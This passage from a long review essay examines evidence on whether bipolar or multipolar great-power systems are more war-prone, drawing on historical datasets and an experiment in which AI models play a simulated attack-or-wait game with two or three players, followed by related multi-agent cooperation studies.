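| Shares of the great powers | Concentration | Share of the top two |
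|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 40% |
| 44, 44, 4, 4, 4 | 0.49 | 88% |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.50 | 70% |

Two equal powers get the same concentration score as five equal powers, and two dominant powers get nearly the same score as one. A finding about concentration is therefore evidence about whether equality among powers is dangerous, but only weak evidence about whether two powers are safer than several.

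### The strongest two powers and the blocs around them

Wayman measured his two kinds of bipolarity, in power and in alliances, separately for 1815 to 1965. He called power bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the great powers' capabilities. For alliances, he defined a bloc as a group of great powers that all had defence pacts with one another, then divided the number of blocs and unattached powers by the number of great powers. For example, one bloc of three powers plus two unattached powers would score 3/5. The alliance score had almost no correlation (0.01) with the two strongest states' share of capabilities.

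Power was spread widely in 34% of the years, and 27% of the great powers' wars began in those years. By a rough calculation, wars were almost 30% less common per year when power was spread out, though the difference could easily be chance. But three-quarters of the wars that began then were large, compared with a quarter of those that began when two states held most of the power. By the same calculation, large wars were about twice as common per year when power was spread out.

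This is weaker support for Waltz on severity than it appears. About two-thirds of Wayman's 150 years count as bipolar, but only the last twenty fall in the Cold War. Most of his bipolar years are from periods when historians usually count five or more great powers, two of which were well ahead. The link between spread-out power and large wars also weakens when he draws the dividing lines elsewhere.

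Blocs showed a different pattern. In the twentieth century, less war followed when blocs loosened. The correlation between loosening and later war was −0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation in war. In the nineteenth century, blocs tended to loosen before wars. Wayman suggests, without testing it, that governments that feared a war dropped their commitments so they could court more possible allies. Twentieth-century governments that expected a war may likewise have tightened their alliances, so the correlation may not mean that looser blocs reduced war.

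Bueno de Mesquita reached a similar result for the twentieth century with different measures. *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* covers about a century and a half and describes blocs by their number, their tightness and how clearly they are separated. He found no support for the usual hypotheses about polarity, but in the twentieth century, increases in tightness were closely linked to both the occurrence and the length of wars.

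Later work on international orders suggests the same. An order here is a group of states that accept common rules, such as the Western liberal order or the Soviet communist one. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller found that orders reduce conflict among their members but increase it with outsiders. According to a review in Law & Liberty, the most peaceful periods were those in which a single order prevailed: the Concert of Europe after 1815 and the years after the Cold War. The Concert had five great powers and the later period had, on most counts, one, so a shared number of poles cannot explain why both were peaceful. But great powers that already get on well are more likely to share an order, so the order may be partly a result of peace.

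### Older and smaller systems

Data from 1816 onwards describe one international system, which was bipolar only once. In *International Subsystems*, Haas looked for more cases in the histories of Europe, Asia and Hawaii. He found more wars under multipolarity and concluded that bipolarity brings fewer but longer ones. But the systems with more poles also had more member states, which may explain the extra wars. He also compared dozens of features across a small number of systems, so some patterns would almost inevitably appear by chance. Wayman, who found smaller wars under bipolarity, objected that Haas labelled whole eras bipolar or multipolar without making clear whether the labels referred to power or alliances.

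Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, compared two periods in Europe. On his count, Europe had several great powers from 1495 to 1521 and two from 1521 to 1559, yet the level of war hardly changed. He attributed the instability in both periods to the advantages of attack, including how easily a conqueror could use what it had taken. In a 1993 exchange with Hopf, *Polarity and International Stability*, Manus Midlarsky replied that polarity matters more when desirable resources are scarce. Hopf's explanation is also open to challenge because Fearon finds in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that wars seem to have been less frequent when attackers had greater advantages.

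*Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare* (Thompson, 1986) tests Waltz's theory against George Modelski's theory of long cycles over a much longer period, from 1494 to 1983. Modelski thought that a series of leading naval powers had each kept order in the world for several decades. Multipolarity is the least stable arrangement in both theories, but in Modelski's, one dominant power is more stable than two. Thompson's evidence fits Modelski's theory better, since there was less war among the global powers when one of them was dominant or nearly so.

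Motin found three lasting cases of systems with three great powers, all from ancient or medieval history: the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great in the third century BC, and two periods in which three states divided China, in the third and sixth centuries AD. These systems had nine central wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. Multipolar Europe had ten from 1556 to 1945, or one every 39 years.

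With only nine and ten wars to compare, the difference could be due to chance. If three powers and several powers were equally prone to war, nine or more of the nineteen wars would fall in the tripolar years about 10% of the time. The tripolar count depends on how Motin divides up the fighting. He notes that warfare among the Three Kingdoms of third-century China was almost continuous and could count as one conflict, which would leave seven tripolar wars, or one every 25 years. He also leaves out a six-year war between Egypt and Macedon because it did not seriously threaten the survival of either.

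Motin argues that polarity is the likely cause because his three cases differ in almost every other way, from military technique to political regime. But in all three, the rivals were successors to a broken empire and wanted to reunite it, which gave them a reason to fight regardless of how many of them there were. The Three Kingdoms ended in conquest by a single state, and so did the sixth-century system soon after its tripolar period, as one would expect in wars of reunification. Modern China, Russia and the United States do not claim the same inheritance.

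The second-strongest state started seven of the nine wars and the weakest started none, which is harder to explain by a shared wish to reunite an empire. Motin argues that the second state can hope to replace the first and knows that the third is unlikely to help the leader, while the third needs both rivals to survive. If this holds more generally, adding a third power makes one state more aggressive and another more cautious, which an average for the whole system would hide.

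### Why the studies disagree

The inconsistency was still unresolved twenty years after Singer, Bremer and Stuckey's study. In *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, Mansfield (1992) found that wars began most often when capabilities were moderately concentrated among the great powers, and less often when the powers were nearly equal or very unequal. He also found that the number of great powers and the inequality among them each change the other's effect on war. Analyzing either factor alone may therefore average together opposite effects.

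| Study | Measure of polarity | Measure of war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singer, Bremer and Stuckey**, 1820–1965 | Inequality among great powers | Amount of war | Equality goes with less war in the nineteenth century and more in the twentieth |
| **Haas**, regional systems | Number of poles, judged era by era | Number and length of wars | Two poles have fewer but longer wars |
| **Bueno de Mesquita**, about 150 years | Number, tightness and separation of blocs | Occurrence and duration | Tighter blocs go with war in the twentieth century |
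| **Wayman**, 1815–1965 | Share of the top two; blocs | Amount and number of wars | Spread-out power goes with larger wars; blocs have opposite effects in the two centuries |
| **Thompson**, 1494–1983 | Dominance among global powers | War among global powers | One dominant power is safest |
| **Mansfield**, nineteenth and twentieth centuries | Inequality and number of great powers | Number of wars | Middling concentration is most dangerous |
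| **Motin**, ancient and medieval cases | Exactly three great powers | Central wars | Three are more dangerous than two or several |

Some of these results only seem to conflict, because frequency, severity and duration are different outcomes. Wayman measures the amount of war in nation-months, where one nation-month is one country at war for one month. A war among ten countries that lasts 50 months counts as 500 nation-months, the same as 25 two-country wars that last ten months each. The two world wars therefore dominate this measure, but they add only two to a count of outbreaks.

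This may explain part of the difference between Mansfield and the earlier studies. The great powers were closest to equality around 1900 and just before the Second World War. Counting outbreaks can show little war at times of near-equality, even though two of those outbreaks were catastrophic, while counting nation-months of war shows a lot.

The measures of polarity also disagree. By Wayman's measure, the great powers' alliances in the 1950s were closer to two blocs than at any time since Napoleon. By Bueno de Mesquita's 1975 measure, which covers all countries, the 1950s were among the four decades with the most alliance multipolarity. His measure counted Finland and Mongolia as a separate cluster in 1960. Because there were ten other clusters, this pair raised the number of possible relationships between clusters from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. Wayman compared eight published measures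 of alliance polarisation with his own and found that some had little relation to each other and others moved in opposite directions.

Researchers also disagree about which conflicts count as wars. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, reports that he and two colleagues found several conflicts since 1945 that the Correlates of War list leaves out, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s and between France and Tunisia in 1961. Their list includes conflicts between states with at least 500 battle deaths. Each category contains so few wars that adding a handful can change a result.

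More years of data don't necessarily add independent cases, and more accurate counts of wars can't add any. Wayman's five-year readings give about thirty observations, but a system usually keeps its structure from one reading to the next, so the several readings from the Cold War are mostly repeated observations of one bipolar period. Hopf made the same criticism of Waltz, whose evidence came from the periods before each world war and from the Cold War.

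### How unusual the Cold War peace was

A long peace can happen by luck. If wars start at random at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). In *War and Peace*, Levy (2002) reports roughly one great-power war per decade over five centuries, and arguably none since 1945. He once used that long record to estimate the chance of no such war from 1945 to 1989 at about 0.5%.

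The answer depends heavily on the rate used for comparison. The table applies the formula to the Cold War, which *The Long Peace: A Reconsideration* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) dates from 1947 to 1989, and to the 73 years from the end of the Korean War to 2026. The second row uses that paper's list of nine wars between 1816 and 1945 that had great powers on both sides.

| Average time between great-power wars | Chance of 42 years without one | Chance of 73 years without one |
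|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| 14.4 years, as in 1816–1945 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 20 years | 12% | 2.6% |
| 30 years | 25% | 9% |

Studying the Cold War because it was peaceful also creates a selection problem, since a long record is likely to contain some unusually long gaps between wars. At an average of one war per decade, the chance of at least one 42-year gap somewhere in 500 years is about a half. But this gap began just as bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived, which makes coincidence a less convincing explanation. The peace has also continued since bipolarity ended, which strengthens the evidence that something changed after 1945 but weakens the evidence that the change was bipolarity.

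All of this assumes that the Korean War doesn't count as a war between great powers. American, British and French troops fought Chinese troops there, and the Correlates of War project treats China as a great power from 1950. If China was one, a great-power war broke out within five years of the start of the long peace. Reiter's list also includes Soviet participation in Korea, so the claim that the superpowers never fought each other depends partly on how much direct involvement counts as war.

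Siverson and Ward argue that comparisons should also allow for the number of pairs of great powers. Counting each pair once for every year, they find 1,476 pair-years from 1816 to 1913 and 628 from 1947 to 2000. Seven pairs went to war in the earlier period and three in the later one, all three in Korea. That gives about 4.7 and 4.8 outbreaks per thousand pair-years. With Korea included, each pair was about as likely to go to war in a given year after 1947 as in the century before 1914, but without it the later rate is zero.

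Siverson and Ward also find that a little over 30% of the peaceful years shared by pairs of great powers belong to overlapping runs of 42 peaceful years. Many of these pairs were arguably friends, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, but they also cite Britain and France, which had 125 years of peace from 1816 despite arms races, colonial disputes and a fear of invasion that led Britain to line its coast with forts. Rivals therefore don't have to be two superpowers to avoid war for a long time. Long peace between pairs doesn't show that peace among all the great powers at once is common, because one war can end the peace for the whole group while most pairs remain at peace.

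Other studies cover all wars between states and test whether war in general changed after 1945. Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates history without such a change by keeping the starting years of 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 and repeatedly giving each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. There were five large wars from 1940 to 2003, about one every 12.8 years, which was not rare enough compared with the simulations to show a change. The pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to show one. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought and why might need less time. The risk of war may still have fallen, since the dates and sizes of wars can prove little on their own.

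*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes in the statistical pattern of deaths around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The last two dates are close to the beginning and end of bipolarity, but the first two don't match any usual date for a change in the number of poles, so the method also detects changes with other causes. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) found no evidence in untransformed data on war sizes that war had either declined or become worse.

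### Separating two poles from nuclear weapons

If the long peace wasn't luck, there are at least four competing explanations for it: two powers had replaced several, both soon had nuclear weapons, their leaders remembered two world wars, and trade was recovering and then growing. These four conditions can combine in sixteen ways, but the great powers have experienced only a few of those combinations since 1816. The record has a large gap even for combinations of the first two conditions.

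| | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Two great powers** | Ancient cases; Europe from 1521 to 1559, on Hopf's count | The Cold War after 1949 |
| **Several great powers** | Europe from 1815 to 1945 | The present, on some counts |

In Motin's wider data, six bipolar systems covering 1,015 years had a central war every 35 years on average, about the same as multipolar Europe's rate of one every 39. A larger dataset gives one every 31 years with two powers and every 85 with several. If these figures are even roughly right, two powers without nuclear weapons have been no safer than several, and possibly much more dangerous. Mearsheimer's doubts about ancient records are a reason to distrust the exact rates, but not to treat them as evidence that bipolarity is safer.

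The Soviet Union did not test a nuclear bomb until 1949, so the first years of the Cold War briefly test bipolarity without mutual nuclear deterrence. No great-power war broke out in those four years, but at the 1816–1945 rate, about three-quarters of four-year periods would pass without one anyway. The end of the Cold War is more informative because one of the two poles disappeared while nuclear weapons remained, and the major powers still did not fight one another. Bipolarity was therefore not necessary for the peace to continue, though it may have helped to establish it.

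Nuclear weapons fit this timing better than the other explanations, but they have not prevented every war involving a nuclear state. China fought the nuclear-armed United States in Korea before it had a bomb of its own, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil when both had nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that nuclear weapons limit wars more reliably than they prevent fighting, but the cases cannot show how several great powers with secure arsenals would behave over a long period.

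Memories of war are a weaker explanation for the peace after 1945 on their own. Europeans remembered the First World War well in 1939 and went to war again, and the peace after 1945 outlasted most of the people who had fought in the Second. But nuclear weapons may have kept the fear of a great war alive after the memories faded, so the two explanations may not be independent.

The evidence that trade prevents war is mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* (2024) repeats an earlier statistical study of military disputes, but uses wars as the outcome and finds that trade has no significant effect. Wayman mentions Correlates of War research that found no relation between trade and either disputes or wars from 1950 to 1976. Trade may still discourage war between some partners, but given these results it is hard to credit trade with the long peace as a whole.

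To separate these explanations properly, researchers would need to compare several independent systems with two great powers and several with more, both with and without nuclear weapons, and all with similar levels of trade and experience of war. Evidence from the missing combination, several great powers with secure nuclear forces, would be especially useful. If those forces had no effect and the powers fought as often as the great powers did from 1816 to 1945, their chance of avoiding war with one another would fall below 5% after about 43 years. If Mearsheimer is right that the present multipolar system began in 2017, that point would come around 2060.

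### Frequency and severity

The historical record doesn't support a general rule that several great powers fight more often than two. Levy finds that wars between great powers became steadily rarer over five centuries. Europe was multipolar for most of that time, so something other than a change to two poles must explain much of the decline. Comparisons of periods with two great powers and periods with several give conflicting results, and the higher rate of war with exactly three is based on nine wars.

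Decolonisation greatly increased the number of countries, and so the number of pairs that could fight, but the number of wars between states stayed about the same. John Vasquez, an American political scientist who studies how disputes escalate, has examined why. Disputes over territory are more likely to become wars than disputes over policy or regimes. A new country could in principle fight any existing one, but it shares a border with only a few. The number of serious territorial disputes may therefore matter more than the number of pairs.

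In Reiter's reading, Braumoeller found no overall trend in the frequency of war between states since 1816. Braumoeller did find that states began conflicts at a rising rate for nearly two centuries, until the end of the Cold War, and at a lower rate afterwards. The two findings are compatible because many conflicts never become wars. In 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Reiter noted that the world had gone seventeen years without a war between states, leaving aside the earlier fighting between Russia and Ukraine, and hoped this might last.

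The evidence against multipolarity is stronger on the severity of wars. Wayman found that wars were larger when power was spread out, and both world wars began among several great powers whose alliances helped to spread the fighting. But the result depends heavily on those two wars. Levy also found that great-power wars became rarer but more severe over the same five centuries, so better weapons and larger armies must explain part of their size. The Cold War does not show that a war between two superpowers would be small, because the superpowers never fought a nuclear war.

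## An experiment that adds a third AI player

When the number of great powers has changed in history, other conditions have changed too, but an experiment can add one player and keep the rest of the game the same. Maxim Chupilkin did this in May 2026 with AI models as the players. He is a doctoral student in international relations and an economist at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, according to his University of Oxford page. War was more common with three players than with two. Part of the increase would be expected from having one more possible attacker, and the rest suggests that players became more willing to attack.

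### How the game works

In each round, all players choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends after any round in which someone attacks. The two-player prompt ranks the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so attacking a passive opponent is best and being attacked while doing nothing is worst.

Chupilkin used ranks because any point values would be arbitrary and might lead the models to do arithmetic with them. But without the size of the payoffs, nobody can calculate how much suspicion would justify an attack.

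In the basic game, two players don't know how many rounds they will play. The program stops the game after ten. From the second round on, each player sees a record of its own past choices and explanations, but never the other player's explanations.

Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. One version has three players. In another, two players know there will be exactly ten rounds, and in the last, two players can send non-binding public messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet each played 20 games of every version, including the original, against copies of themselves. That makes 80 games per version and 320 in total.

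### Results

| | Two players | Three players | Two players, known end | Two players, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Games ending in war** | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |
| **GPT-5** | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| **Gemini** | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| **Sonnet** | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| **Wars that began in round one** | 51 of 52 | 59 of 65 | 60 of 80 | 33 of 34 |
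| **Average peaceful rounds before a war** | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.70 | 0.03 |
| **Wars with only one attacker** | 25 (48%) | 14 (22%) | 28 (35%) | 27 (79%) |

All four models went to war more often with three players than with two, but their rates differed greatly. GPT-5 went to war in nearly every game of every kind, while Sonnet never did in its 40 two-player games without a known end.

Most wars began in the first round. Of the 29 basic games that got through that round without war, only one ended in war later. With three players, 21 games got through the first round without war, and six of them ended in war later, four between the third and ninth rounds and two in the tenth.

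Wars among three players usually had more than one attacker. Two players attacked in 18 of these wars, and all three attacked in 33. Chupilkin concludes that adding a third player makes both war and broad escalation more likely.

When Chupilkin left out any one model, war was still most common in games with a known end, followed by games with three players, the basic game, and games with messages. In a regression that accounts for each model's general tendency to fight, adding a third player makes war an estimated 16.3 percentage points more likely, with a standard error of 4.7, so a range of roughly 7 to 25 points is plausible.

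These checks make it unlikely that the increase comes from only one model or a few odd games, but they do not test other wordings of the prompt. Chupilkin argues that there is no natural population of prompts to sample from, and that even small changes in wording could create a different game. That is a fair reason not to expect identical percentages from every wording, but testing a few reasonable alternatives would still have shown whether the increase appeared with them too.

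The checks also don't show why war became more common, since a third possible attacker can raise the war rate even if nobody's behaviour changes.

### Separating numbers from behaviour

The simplest test of behaviour is to count attackers instead of wars. Chupilkin does not report the share of players that attacked, but it can be calculated from the number of attackers in each war. With two players, 25 wars had one attacker and 27 had two, so 79 of the 160 players (49%) attacked. With three players, 14 wars had one attacker, 18 had two and 33 had three, so 149 of the 240 players (62%) attacked.

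So the attack rate rose as well as the war rate.

The next calculation, which is also not in the paper, gives the war rate expected with three players if behaviour had stayed the same. If the players in the two-player game choose independently, a war rate of W implies that each attacks with probability 1 − √(1 − W). GPT-5 Mini's war rate was 75%, so both players held back in a quarter of its games, which implies that each held back half the time. With three such players, all would hold back in an eighth of games, and the war rate would be 87.5%.

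| | War rate with two players | Implied chance that each player attacks | Expected war rate with three | Actual war rate with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95% | 78% | 98.9% | 100% |
| **Gemini** | 90% | 68% | 96.8% | 100% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75% | 50% | 87.5% | 95% |
| **Sonnet** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| **Average** | 65% | 49% | 70.8% | 81.3% |

Adding a third player would therefore have raised the war rate from 65% to about 71% even if the players' behaviour had not changed. That is a little over a third of the actual increase, so a change in behaviour would have to account for the remaining ten percentage points.

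The calculation needs to treat each model separately because a third copy of Sonnet adds no risk if Sonnet never attacks, and a third copy of GPT-5 adds very little because its games nearly always end in war anyway. Applying the same formula to the overall rate of 65% would give 79%, which would wrongly suggest that the number of players explains almost everything.

Assuming that the players choose independently is unusually safe here, because in the first round they have no history to react to and cannot see each other's choices. The two-player results also fit this assumption well, since the implied probabilities predict 26 wars in which both players attack and there were 27.

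The same probabilities predict how many attackers the three-player games should have had.

| Attackers | Games expected if behaviour stayed the same | Actual games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 15 |
| One | 13.9 | 14 |
| Two | 24.5 | 18 |
| Three | 18.3 | 33 |

Adding a third player would by itself have raised the share of wars with more than one attacker, because three players have more ways to attack together. Chupilkin points out that this share was 78.5% in three-player wars, compared with 52% in two-player wars, but it would have been about 75% if the players' behaviour had not changed. It is more surprising that all three players attacked 33 times, since unchanged behaviour would have produced about 18 such cases.

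A similar correction applies to the games with messages, in which 79% of wars had only one attacker. Two attacks coincide less often when fewer players attack, so at the war rates in those games, about 66% of wars would have only one attacker anyway. Chupilkin infers that messages are especially good at preventing mutual first strikes, but the difference between 79% and 66% is small enough to be chance.

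The experiment also understates how much the number of players could matter in a mixed group, because each model played only against itself. If the players in each game were drawn at random from the four models and kept their two-player probabilities, the war rate would be about 74% with two players and 87% with three, an increase of 13 points instead of six. The increase is larger because any added player could be a GPT-5, whereas a group made up only of Sonnets stays peaceful at any size.

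### How much depends on Sonnet

Sonnet had no wars in 20 two-player games and six in 20 three-player games. By the calculation above, three-player games produced about 8.4 more wars than the number of players alone would explain, and Sonnet accounts for six of those. Without Sonnet, the war rate rises from 86.7% to 98.3%, compared with the 94.4% expected from the number of players alone. The number of players then explains two-thirds of the increase instead of a third. The remaining difference is two or three wars in 60 games, and a total at least that high would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

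The other three models' war rates were already between 75% and 95%, which left little room for them to rise, so the number of attackers is more informative. Sonnet's six wars must have had between 6 and 18 attackers, which leaves 131 to 143 for the other models. Their attack rate therefore rose from 66% (79 of 120 players) to between 73% and 79%. Chance could easily produce the lower figure but probably not the higher one. Even if all three players attacked in all of Sonnet's wars, the other models would have had 27 wars with three attackers, well above the 18 expected. Excluding Sonnet therefore weakens the evidence that players became more likely to attack, but some evidence remains.

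Sonnet's six wars were probably the six that began after the first round. Chupilkin does not give the timing for each model, but the other models had 59 wars with three players, the same as the number of wars that began in the first round. In the games with a known end, both numbers were 60. The simplest explanation is that Sonnet never attacked in the first round in any version of the game.

If so, the third player made a long peace more likely to break down, rather than making Sonnet more suspicious at the start. The averages imply that the four wars between the third and ninth rounds each followed about three peaceful rounds. The two wars in the tenth round may owe as much to a guess about when the game would end as to the third player. In its explanations, Sonnet called that round a "natural focal point" for attacking at the end of the game, although the prompt never mentions ten rounds.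 But all 20 of Sonnet's two-player games also reached the tenth round, and nobody attacked. A third player adds one more who might act on such a guess.

Chupilkin suggests that knowing when the game would end mostly moved war to the start. That fits the three models other than Sonnet. But if Sonnet fought the 20 later wars, it kept the peace for nearly seven rounds on average and attacked as the end approached.

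Sonnet's six wars in three-player games and none in 20 two-player games are unlikely to be pure luck. If its war rate were the same in both kinds of game, all six wars would fall among the three-player games only about 1% of the time. But Sonnet may still have a small chance of war in two-player games. A true rate of 14% would produce 20 peaceful games in a row about one time in twenty. At that rate, we would expect about four Sonnet wars in the three-player games from the number of players alone, and six would be unremarkable. The overall prediction would rise from 71% to 76%. The number of players could therefore explain as much as two-thirds of the full increase, even with Sonnet included. Only more two-player games with Sonnet could narrow this down.

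### What the players wrote

Each player had to explain its choice, and Chupilkin used these explanations to look for reasons behind the results. In the basic game, players who attacked usually argued that attacking rules out the worst outcome and might bring the best, while those who held back argued that a long peace could be worth more than one successful attack. Sonnet, for example, wrote that it held back in the first round "to signal cooperation and test if we can establish a mutually beneficial pattern".

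Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases. Explanations about precaution or pre-emption made up 27.9% with two players and 34.4% with three, while those about the value of cooperating when the end is unknown fell from 50.8% to 41.1%. With a known end, reasoning backwards from the last round rose from 1.2% to 27.3%. With messages, talk of trust and signals rose from 5.1% to 14%.

The change between two and three players fits the view that a third player makes each of the others feel less safe. But few players wrote specifically about having two opponents. GPT-5's summary of the three-player game was that attacking benefits a player if the others are passive and protects it if they are not. That argument works just as well against one opponent.

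The percentages also give long games far more weight than short ones, so a shift in the overall mix is weak evidence of how a typical game went. A two-player game that ends in the first round yields two explanations, and one that lasts ten rounds yields 20. Sonnet played only a quarter of the basic games, but its 20 peaceful games account for 400 of the roughly 666 explanations, or 60%. If the late wars were in Sonnet's games, its share with three players was about 72%.

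The shift may simply reflect the larger number of attacks. The percentages work out to about 186 precautionary entries with two players and 254 with three, an increase of 68, while the number of attacks rose by 70. If attackers nearly always give precaution as their reason, more attacks will produce more such entries, whatever caused the attacks.

It is also unclear whether the explanations came before the choices, because the prompt asks for the action first, then the message, then the reasoning. A model that fills in the fields in that order has already chosen its action before it writes an explanation. Some models work through a problem privately before they answer, however, so the explanation may still reflect what led to the choice. Chupilkin treats the explanations as a record of what the players considered relevant just before acting, but warns that they are generated text and do not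 give direct access to a mind. Chupilkin also recommends checking the phrase-based sorting against human coders who do not know which game an entry came from.

Even accurate explanations would not easily separate fear from greed, because both are reasons to attack in this game. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a better test, an experiment with 176 people in which an attacker lost a little and the opponent lost more. Attacking therefore made sense only out of spite or to avoid being attacked. Fear increased aggression, but spite did not. A three-player version of that game with AI players would show more directly whether adding a third player increases fear.

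### Messages that arrive too late

Allowing players to send messages cut the war rate from 65% to 42.5%, the largest improvement in the experiment. Reading each other's messages can explain almost none of this drop, because players see them only from the second round on. The number of wars that began in the first round fell from 51 to 33, while only one war began later in games with messages and one in games without.

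The difference in the opening round must therefore have come from the prompt. Players who know that they can talk may expect more cooperation, or writing a friendly message may make a friendly choice more likely. Neither explanation would show that exchanging messages prevents war. A Gemini player called attack "the most robust strategy in Period 1", and one GPT-5 player used its message to announce that it was attacking at once, although an attack in the first round ends the game before anyone can read such a warning.

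Where peace lasted, each model used messages differently. GPT-5 proposed rules, such as giving one round's notice before any attack, in 29.2% of its messages and openly argued for attacking in another 48.6%. It kept the peace in only two of its 20 games with messages, so most of its longer exchanges must come from those two. Sonnet wrote about trust and partnership in 37% of its messages, and Gemini appealed to shared long-term gains in 35.9%. GPT-5 Mini mostly repeated a short promise to do nothing and asked for the same in return.

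Chupilkin did not test messages with three players, so the experiment cannot show whether communication would offset the effect of the third player. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested messages among four AI players and got mixed results. In a Stag Hunt, where no player gains by lying, letting each of four different models send a single word raised cooperation from zero to 96.7%.

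Madmoun and Lahlou also tried a game in which players contribute to a common fund, can profit by contributing less, and can pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 because other players exploited and punished those who announced that they would cooperate. When they made contributions much more valuable, messages raised both contributions and earnings. Chupilkin's war game resembles the common fund game more than the Stag Hunt, since a player can gain by falsely promising peace. Messages may therefore help three players less than they seem to help two.

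### What the game cannot test

Players in Chupilkin's game choose whether to attack but not whom, so the three-player version leaves out nearly everything that the argument over multipolarity is about. Two players cannot agree to attack the third, and nobody can single out the strongest. Because the game ends with the first attack, nobody can help the victim or punish the attacker. All players are equally strong, so none is a potential conqueror whom the others have reason to contain.

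The game also gives the lowest-ranked outcome to every player who does nothing when another player attacks, whether or not they are the target. In the three-person duel and in Copeland's theory, by contrast, a player can come out ahead by letting the others fight.

The three-player ranking leaves some outcomes without a clear rank. It covers attacking alone, peace, general attack and doing nothing while someone else attacks, but not attacking together with one other player while the third does nothing. That outcome occurred in 18 games and matters most for theories of coalitions. It should be better for the attackers than a general war if they share the spoils, but it may be no better if they end up fighting each other. The models had to act without a stated rank for it, and because the paper prints only the two-player prompt, other researchers cannot see exactly what information the models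 were given.

The experiment therefore tests what happens when there are more possible first attackers and nobody can do anything about them. The result gives Waltz's view some support, because players did not become more cautious when they had more rivals to worry about. But it does not test his claim that leaders misjudge coalitions, since the experiment has no coalitions. The results are also compatible with Morgenthau's view that a third power can keep the peace by threatening to join the victim.

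An earlier experiment by the same author suggests that some of the features missing from the war game would matter to AI players. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) described 640 possible military interventions to a model and ran each description 100 times. The model's support for intervening averaged about 30 out of 100 and depended most on the chance of victory and on support at home. The war game doesn't include support at home, and players have no chance of victory to weigh because every attack simply happens and all players are equally strong.

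Such games can include unequal strength and alliances. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and Russia in a dispute over Greenland, in 3,604 games. The roles differ in power and in what they value, and one ally can threaten another. This realism makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of players, because the players differ in so many other ways. Chupilkin's simple game avoids this problem.

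Chupilkin accepts most of these limits, presenting the experiment mainly as a demonstration of a method and cautioning that its results are not direct evidence of how states behave. Chupilkin also lists features to add next, including private information, coalitions, costly messages and reputation. The most useful addition for the argument over polarity would be a small change that lets an attacker name its target and lets the third player choose whether to help the victim, join the attacker or stay out.

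### The same question with human players

People also cooperate less in larger groups. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* compares a Prisoner's Dilemma for two people with one for eleven. With about 75 people in each condition, significantly fewer cooperated in the larger group. They played only once, so this is reasonably comparable to a game that AI players usually ended in the first round. But a comparison of two players with eleven is weak evidence about the effect of adding a third.

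Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, come closer. They had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. A player's earnings depended on the share of the others who cooperated, so earnings were defined even when some cooperated and others defected. Group size did not change what a player earned when everyone cooperated, when everyone defected, or when the player was the only one to cooperate or defect. Cooperation was therefore as easy to sustain in a group of nine as in a pair, if everyone expected it.

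Average cooperation still fell steadily, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to doubt about what the others will do. Under the version of their formula most favourable to cooperation, a person in a pair should cooperate if the other has at least a 0.2% chance of cooperating. That threshold rises to about 4% for each of the others in a group of three, and about 45% in a group of nine. When they raised the reward for being the only one to defect, the effect of group size became too small to distinguish from chance, probably because cooperation was already harder in small groups.

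Groups of three did better than the steady decline suggests. Each person played 21 games. Between the first seven and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and by 45 in groups of three. Groups of four or more did not learn to cooperate in this way. Groups of three could also recover from a bad start, because a defection did not end the game. Those whose games lasted longest eventually cooperated about as much as pairs.

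Chupilkin's players had neither advantage. An attack ended the game, and players began each new game with no record of earlier ones, so they could not learn from experience that three players could keep the peace. The third player might have a smaller effect if the AI players remembered earlier games, though the effect could also grow if they mostly remembered war.

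## Other simulations with many AI players, and what they can show about states

Chupilkin's game shows what can happen when one more AI player joins and almost everything else stays the same. Three other studies vary the number of AI players, but they use markets, common funds and board games, and none measures whether war breaks out between states. The simulations that look most like international crises keep the number of states fixed.

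### Studies that vary the number of players

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, compared groups of 4 players with groups of 64. They asked three small commercial models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to write strategies for three games and then turn each strategy into code. Some prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and others for one that served the individual player. In every round a player either cooperates or looks after itself, knowing only how many players cooperated in the previous round.

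In the first game, players can pay into a common fund, which doubles in value before everyone gets an equal share. In the second, everyone benefits if at least half of the players contribute to preventing a disaster. In the third, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, which shrinks if too many of them take too much.

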